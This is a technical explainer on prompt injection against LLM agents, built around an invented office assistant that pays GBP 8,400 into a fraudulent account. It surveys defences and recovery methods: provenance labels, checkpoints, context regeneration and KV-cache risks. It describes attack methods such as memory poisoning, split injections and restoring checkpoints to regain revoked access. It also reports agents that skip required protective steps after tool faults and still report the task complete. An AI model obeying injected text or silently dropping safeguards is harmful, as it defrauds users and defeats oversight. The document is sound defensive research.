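The strictest control blocks all persistent writes after the first untrusted read. It has to cover the notes tool, any file the harness loads, scheduled tasks and the automatic end-of-session summary. The supplier's account then never reaches memory, even if the model obeys the email completely. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports a similar result for AgentWorm. Running the agent in a temporary sandbox that couldn't change its start-up file reduced the full attack to zero, while the best written warning only reduced it from 65 to 37 per cent.

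This control severely limits an agent that is meant to learn. An assistant that opens the inbox every morning would remember nothing from the rest of the day, including the user's corrections. The company can recover some of these memories by letting the user press a button to save a message they typed, since the harness has the exact words and no outsider wrote them. The agent would still lose what it learned from its own work.

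*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes a less restrictive arrangement. The harness seals the files with the most authority so the agent can't edit them. It allows only information in a defined format into trusted long-term memory, which keeps out free-form summaries. The agent can then remember an invoice date but not a new rule about how to behave. The account number would also fit the format, so the company still needs to know who supplied it.

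A provenance label on every entry records where its content came from. The note's label would show that the number came from the supplier's email in turn 3, and the payment monitor would not accept the note as evidence in any later session. The harness also has to copy that label to any summary of the email.

Tan and colleagues' defence, DASGuard, works on this principle. It labels content by source and scans each change to a sensitive file for text that would direct the agent later. If the text didn't come from a trusted source, DASGuard removes it or marks it as an unverified claim before the file is saved. DASGuard reduced the attack success rate on ClawTrojan from 95.5 to 15.8 per cent. Without the source labels, the rate was 92.7 per cent. DASGuard also interfered with 13.0 per cent of 92 harmless steps, compared with 1.1 per cent without a defence. Tan and colleagues haven't tested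 it against attackers who know how it works.

Labels protect less when the model has to enforce them. Xu and colleagues stored the developer's rules and the user's preferences separately and told the model that the rules always take priority. The attack succeeded in 5.6 to 8.3 per cent of cases with GPT-5 mini, 2.8 to 58.3 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 63.9 to 100 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on the software framework. The models often followed the user's preference even after reading the rule it conflicted with.

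User review lets the agent keep learning but takes up the user's attention. Gadgil and colleagues recommend it for the files with the most influence, which change rarely enough for someone to read each edit. The harness should show the exact text and its source, because the agent's own report isn't reliable. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura and Güler (2026) planted instructions in such files telling agents to write insecure code. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, named the file in about two-thirds of its final messages. OpenCode, another coding agent, mentioned it almost only in its reasoning, which the developer may never read. Agents sometimes wrote the insecure code even when they flagged the file as an attack.

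The company can also let entries expire. If notes from untrusted sources last a week, the false account will be gone before next month's invoice, but not before a payment due tomorrow. The assistant will also lose anything true it learned from those sources about a monthly task. A note that is saved again has to keep the expiry date set by its original source. Otherwise an attacker can renew it indefinitely, as Yang and colleagues did with the sliding window.

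Assuming breach means treating a message from another agent as untrusted if that agent might have been compromised. When the office assistant writes to the purchasing agent after turn 3, the message should carry the email's label, and the purchasing agent should lose the same tools as if it had read the email itself. If agents message each other constantly, one outside email could soon leave all of them unable to pay or send anything. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which defences that slowed the spread of malicious instructions also made agents worse at working together. The company can limit this disruption if agents exchange fixed fields, such as an invoice number and an amount, and the purchasing agent takes the account number from its own supplier record.

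## What should be stopped, undone and restored after a takeover is found?

A company that finds a takeover should first stop whatever can still do harm, then work out what the attacker caused, and only then repair the damage and let the agent continue. Suppose the office assistant had no limits on its tools and obeyed the supplier's email completely. In turn 3 it emailed the ledger to the outside address and saved the new account to memory. In turn 5 it paid £8,400 into that account. Minutes later, a clerk noticed that the account number on the bank's confirmation didn't match the ledger.

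The response has seven steps:

1. Hold every pending action.
2. Revoke the agent's credentials.
3. Preserve the record.
4. Find the step at which the injection entered.
5. List everything derived from it.
6. Reverse committed actions where possible.
7. Choose how to resume.

Holding and revoking come before any investigation because the attacker could do more damage in the meantime. The company has to copy the record before it repairs anything, since repairs alter or delete evidence. It needs the list before it reverses actions or resumes work, because anything missing from the list will stay in place.

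### The first minutes

The harness blocks all further tool calls from the session but keeps the session open, because closing it may delete context that investigators need. It also pauses any agent that has received a message from the assistant. The clerk phones the bank immediately, which may be able to cancel the £8,400 payment if it hasn't yet been sent. Somebody also moves the supplier's email out of the inbox, since the restored assistant may otherwise read it again.

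Holding one session doesn't stop the others. Another session may already have loaded the false account from memory, and the attacker may have obtained an access token. The company therefore withdraws the assistant's access at the bank, the mail server and the notes store.

Revocation works only if each service checks the permission again when the agent acts. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Detour Is the Danger* with a system called ARGUS. They scripted 112 operations, including payments, whose authorisation expired, changed or became unavailable after planning. A version of ARGUS that checked permissions again just before each operation rejected all 112, while a version that relied on the permissions from the start of the session rejected none.

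Next, somebody copies the agent's context and memory, the affected files and the original email, including its hidden text, to storage the agent can't change. A protected log should already hold the tool calls, but it may not contain the text the agent read.

### Finding where the injection entered

In the invented session, investigators can search the record for the account number on the bank's confirmation. The number first appears in the supplier's email in turn 3. They should also check the agent's memory from before the session and the supplier's earlier emails, because the attacker may have succeeded before the first visible harm.

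The search is harder when the attacker has spread the instructions over several texts. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with reviews of 30 products. Each product had seven genuine reviews and three fake ones that together contained an injection. A detector that read each review separately missed 32 per cent of the fake reviews in one style of attack and 64 per cent in another. When the same detector read the reviews in groups, with an added check for text that didn't fit its surroundings, the misses fell to 2 and 4 per cent. Investigators who check emails one at a time could likewise miss a split instruction.

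### Listing what came from it

Recovery has to cover every place from which the attacker's text could return, because an attacker needs only one route that works. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a review of 683 papers on agents that update their own memory, tools or skills. They found little evidence on how to repair content derived from bad input, or on whether repaired agents stay safe once they resume work.

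For the office assistant, the list might look like this:

| Item | What the company can do |
|---|---|
| The email containing the ledger | Limit the consequences, since it can't retrieve the data |
| The note of the new account | Delete it, along with any copies in summaries or backups |
| The summary in turn 3 | Correct it if it told the user about a new account |
| The notice in turn 4 | Read it, and keep it if it is correct |
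| The £8,400 payment | Ask the bank to cancel or recall it |
| The invoice's "paid" status | Correct it before paying the real supplier |

The notice belongs on the list because the model wrote it with the supplier's email in its context. It may still be harmless, and a person can check its few lines about opening hours in a minute.

People or ordinary software should carry out these repairs, not the compromised assistant. Afterwards, the company can give a new session a test bank account and ask it to prepare next month's payment. If the false account appears, the list of repairs was incomplete.

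### Four ways to resume

| Way to resume | When it is justified | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| End the session | The work is finished, or nobody can tell when the injection entered | The whole conversation, including correct work |
| Remove the injected text and continue | The agent hasn't yet acted on the text or repeated it | Any genuine text removed by mistake |
| Return to a checkpoint | The company knows the entry step and has a saved state from before it | Everything since the checkpoint, including legitimate changes |
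| Start afresh with only verified facts | The work must continue and trusted records contain the facts it needs | Anything that no trusted record confirms |

After the payment in turn 5, removing the email's hidden text isn't enough, because the false account number is now also in the agent's payment call, the bank's confirmation and possibly the summary. Ending the session is safe once the saved note is gone, but it leaves the real supplier unpaid. Restoring a checkpoint from the end of turn 2 would be reasonable, since it would contain the ledger and nothing from the email.

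Starting a new session suits this case best because the remaining task needs few facts. The new session gets the user's request from the harness's record, the account number from a ledger that the agent can't edit, and the amount from the purchase order. It doesn't need the rest of the ledger, the supplier's email or the earlier conversation.

### Removing the injected text

PromptLocate, the method from the review experiment, can also clean a text so that the agent can continue. It runs only after something else has detected an injection, and it works in three stages:

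1. It splits the text into segments wherever two neighbouring words differ sharply in meaning.
2. A detector finds the earliest segment that makes the text up to that point look contaminated. PromptLocate sets that segment aside and repeats the search until the rest looks clean.
3. A small language model looks for data that came with the instructions, such as an account number, because a detector trained to recognise instructions often misses it.

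For the last stage, let b be the clean text before the suspect segments s, and r the text after them. PromptLocate computes

log P(r | b) − log P(r | b, s),

where P is the probability that the model would write r after reading the text on the right of the bar. A positive score means that the suspect segments make the following text less likely, which suggests that they don't belong there.

Jia and colleagues tested the method on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now an old model. The success score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the agent carries out the attacker's task.

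| Setting | Injected words found | Removed words that were injected | Success score before | Success score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 96% | 98% | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Travel | 94% | 86% | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Slack messages | 73% | 97% | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Office work | 90% | 86% | 0.23 | 0.06 |

In the Slack setting, PromptLocate left more than a quarter of the injected words in place. The attack's success score still fell from 0.92 to 0.05, because the method had usually removed the parts that made the attack work. But in a real session, the leftover words would stay in the context until the session ended. In the travel and office settings, about one in seven of the removed words was genuine, which could matter if one was an amount or a due date.

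The agents in this test hadn't yet acted on the injected text. AgentSentry's repair step also cleans the context before a harmful call runs. Removing the injected text is therefore a good choice for the office assistant if an alarm comes in turn 3 before the agent has sent anything. Like AgentSentry, PromptLocate would probably miss a false account number stated as a plain fact.

### Returning to a checkpoint

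*ELEPHANTAGENT* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can save a checkpoint after every user request. A checkpoint contains the tool descriptions, the standing instructions, the conversation and selected files. The system also computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the saved state, and stores it on separate protected machines. If someone alters a checkpoint, it no longer matches the stored digest.

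In the recovery test, a coding agent read a software package's release notice where an attacker had inserted a request for the agent's current work. GPT-6 Astra, acting as auditor, then read the recorded history and looked for the first step at which outside content had introduced an instruction that departed from the intended ones. In all ten attacked sessions it correctly identified step 3 of 5, and the system returned to step 2. It flagged none of ten clean sessions. Without this system, the injected text stayed in the agent's saved state every time.

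The recovery command took about 1.8 seconds, not counting the audit, and the whole system made coding tasks take 2 to 7 per cent longer. The auditor supplies only a step number, so if the injected text misled it, the auditor could choose the wrong checkpoint but couldn't write anything into the restored state.

This test was small and simple, with one openly worded instruction in a five-step history. Even with ten successes out of ten, the true failure rate could still be about 30 per cent. The auditor was also looking for instructions, so it might overlook a false fact too.

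Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back old permissions. In another test by Jin and colleagues, a company changed its instructions to withdraw an outside reviewer's access to confidential code. An attacker then restored the earlier version, and the unprotected agent sent the code to that reviewer in all ten trials. An honest administrator who restores an old checkpoint could cause the same problem. The company should keep its lists of revoked permissions and blocked accounts outside the agent's checkpoints and reapply them after every restoration.

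The restored assistant also has no record of the payment, which happened after the checkpoint. Jin's team warns that an agent may repeat an action after a crash for a similar reason, and recommends giving each request a unique reference so that the receiving service ignores repeats. In the invented session, such a check could block the correct payment because the accounting software already lists the invoice as paid. Someone has to record the first payment as fraudulent before the company can pay the supplier.

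### Starting afresh from verified facts

Instead of cleaning a context, which requires finding everything bad in it, the company can build a new one from an approved list. Anything not on the list stays out by default. *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with agents that write code. One agent sent another a message that could contain both a fact needed for the task and an attacker's instruction.

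The ESC-CR system first checks whether the finished program does anything that the user's task and the company's policy don't allow. If so, ESC-CR discards the program, the message responsible and anything recorded as derived from them. If it can't identify the message responsible, it discards every untrusted message that the agent could see.

ESC-CR then compares the factual claims in the message with trusted records. It keeps a claim only if the records support it, and takes the value from the records, not the message. The new context contains the user's task, the list of permitted effects, the verified facts and a fixed category for the refusal. The agent writes a new program from this context, and the system checks it again.

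The experiments compared ESC-CR with simpler responses, allowing two attempts in each case. When the agent tried again with the message and the rejected program still in its context, it produced a correct and safe program at most 8.5 per cent of the time, and the rate was often zero. When the task didn't depend on the message, starting again from the user's request alone worked about as well as ESC-CR, and slightly better with two of the three models.

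ESC-CR had a clearer advantage when the message contained a necessary fact. In the best case, the agent succeeded 63 per cent of the time with ESC-CR, compared with 18.5 per cent when the system discarded the whole message. In the worst case, the rates were 30.5 and 28.5 per cent. All three models were small, with at most about 9 billion parameters.

Xu and colleagues also report that none of 2,240 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against the defended agents. But without a defence, the same agents resisted only one attack and completed only 9 of 120 harmless tasks securely, so the result is weak evidence about more capable agents.

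The method can keep only facts that exist in a trusted record, so it would work for the office assistant's regular supplier but not for a new one.

### Why "ignore that email" is not a reset

Telling the assistant to ignore the supplier's email and carry on would leave the email in the context, though it would be the quickest repair.

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested a related problem. A user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then withdrew the claim or asked the model to disregard it. The experiment covered seven models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of 500 questions, making 14 combinations. To measure the remaining influence, Shnaidman compared the probability of the wrong answer after the reset with its probability in a clean conversation:

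Δ = p(wrong answer after reset) − p(wrong answer in a clean context).

After an ordinary request to reset, Mistral-7B's probability of choosing the wrong answer on the harder questions was still 66 percentage points higher (Δ = 0.659) than if the user had never mentioned that answer. Shnaidman counted a combination as restored only if several measures, including accuracy and Δ, returned close to their clean values.

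| Repair | Combinations restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Retraction, system instruction or self-check, with the history kept | 2–3 |
| A neutral summary in place of the history | 11 |
| A reconstruction of the factual task | 12 |
| Removal of all the history containing the false claim | 14 |

The last result is almost guaranteed, because removing that history nearly recreates the clean conversation, so the low numbers for instructions are more informative. Adding trusted evidence while keeping the history raised accuracy from 36.8 to 92.9 per cent. The models still chose the user's wrong answer 4.3 per cent of the time, which is too often for an agent that handles payments.

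These were false claims by a user, not injected instructions, and the models were much smaller than those behind current commercial agents. Applying the result to the office assistant is therefore an inference, but a plausible one, because the supplier's account number is also a false claim that stays in the context.

### Model state that survives a rollback

Deleting the email from the transcript may also not be enough. The software that runs a model saves the results of processing earlier text in a key/value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. If an application deletes part of a conversation but keeps using the same cache, the model can still respond to the deleted text.

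*ABORTED BUT NOT FORGOTTEN* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested seven openly available models in nine situations each. An agent read an attacker's text, and the application rejected that part of the conversation and removed it from the transcript. The agent then had to send a confidential file to an approved recipient. The researchers gave the model the same new text twice, once with the old cache and once with a cache rebuilt from the cleaned transcript.

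With the old cache, the agent sent the file to the attacker in 25 of the 63 cases, although the attacker's text wasn't in the request. Two models failed in all nine situations and three in none. The agent never sent the file when the cache was rebuilt. To rule out other explanations, Zhang and Yang replaced only the attacker's words in the cached text with neutral ones of the same length, and all 25 failures disappeared.

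A built-in rollback function may not solve the problem. When the application used the one in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, the transcript was correct but the old cache remained. The agent then sent the file to the attacker in 25 of 45 cases.

The problem affects only applications that keep using the same stored session after a rollback. Many services look up cached work by the exact text of each new request, so they can't bring back text that the request no longer contains. A company may be unable to see which method its model provider uses, so after restoring a checkpoint, the harness should open a new model session and send it only the restored text.

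### Blocking one call and letting the agent replan

A company may not want to stop a whole session because of one uncertain alarm. The monitor could block only the payment to the new account and let the assistant continue. But the assistant would still be trying to get the invoice paid, so it might ask the purchasing agent to make the payment, or add the new account to the supplier list and try again.

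The main ARGUS experiments show how an agent can lose a protection while working around a problem. Ma and colleagues gave seven models tasks with files, uploads and databases. Each task required a protective step, such as backing up a file before changing it or scanning a document before uploading it. The researchers then made tools fail, either at random or specifically at the protective step.

| Condition | Runs | Runs without the required protection | Protection lost after a fault |
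|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 251 | 33.5% | – |
| Random faults | 247 | 37.2% | 9 (3.6%) |
| Targeted faults | 249 | 49.4% | 41 (16.5%) |

In 39 of the 50 runs that lost protection after a fault, the agent still completed the task, so a user who looked only at the result would have seen nothing wrong. Random faults affected the protective step less often, which explains part of the difference between 41 and 9. Agents also often skipped the step when there was no fault, leaving 84 runs unprotected. Models differed widely. DeepSeek Flash, for example, kept the protection in all 36 of its targeted runs.

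Clearer error messages didn't reliably help. In 68 runs of a follow-up experiment, agents planned an unprotected action even after a verification tool correctly reported that the protective step had failed.

These experiments included no attacker's text. The agents left out a protection while trying to finish the user's task. We are inferring that a compromised agent would do the same after a refusal, but it would have an additional reason to look for another route, because its context still contains the attacker's instructions.

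ARGUS prevents this by attaching each condition to the action's effect instead of to one tool or plan. In a further 864 runs, agents lost protection 97 times without this enforcement and never with it. But refusals alone left much of the work unfinished. When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with only refusals, and 21 of 33 when trusted software also told it how to proceed safely.

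When an alarm is uncertain, the office assistant's monitor should refuse any transfer to an unapproved account, by any route, and offer to pay the account in the ledger instead. Once the company knows that a takeover has happened, it should not let the agent replan in the same context.

### What no rollback can undo

Restoring the assistant affects only what it does next. The attacker still has the ledger. The company can change any password in it, but can't make the prices, debts and customer names secret again. It can warn the people affected and watch for fraud that uses their details, and it may have a legal duty to report the leak.

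A sent message is just as hard to take back. The company can send a correction, but the recipient may already have read the original or acted on it. If the assistant passed the hidden instructions to a customer, the customer may need to apply the same seven-step response to their own agent.

Once the £8,400 has reached the attacker's account, the company's bank can only ask for its return. Whether the money comes back may depend on how quickly the attacker moves it. The company still owes the real supplier £8,400, so without a refund it will pay £16,800 in total for the invoice.
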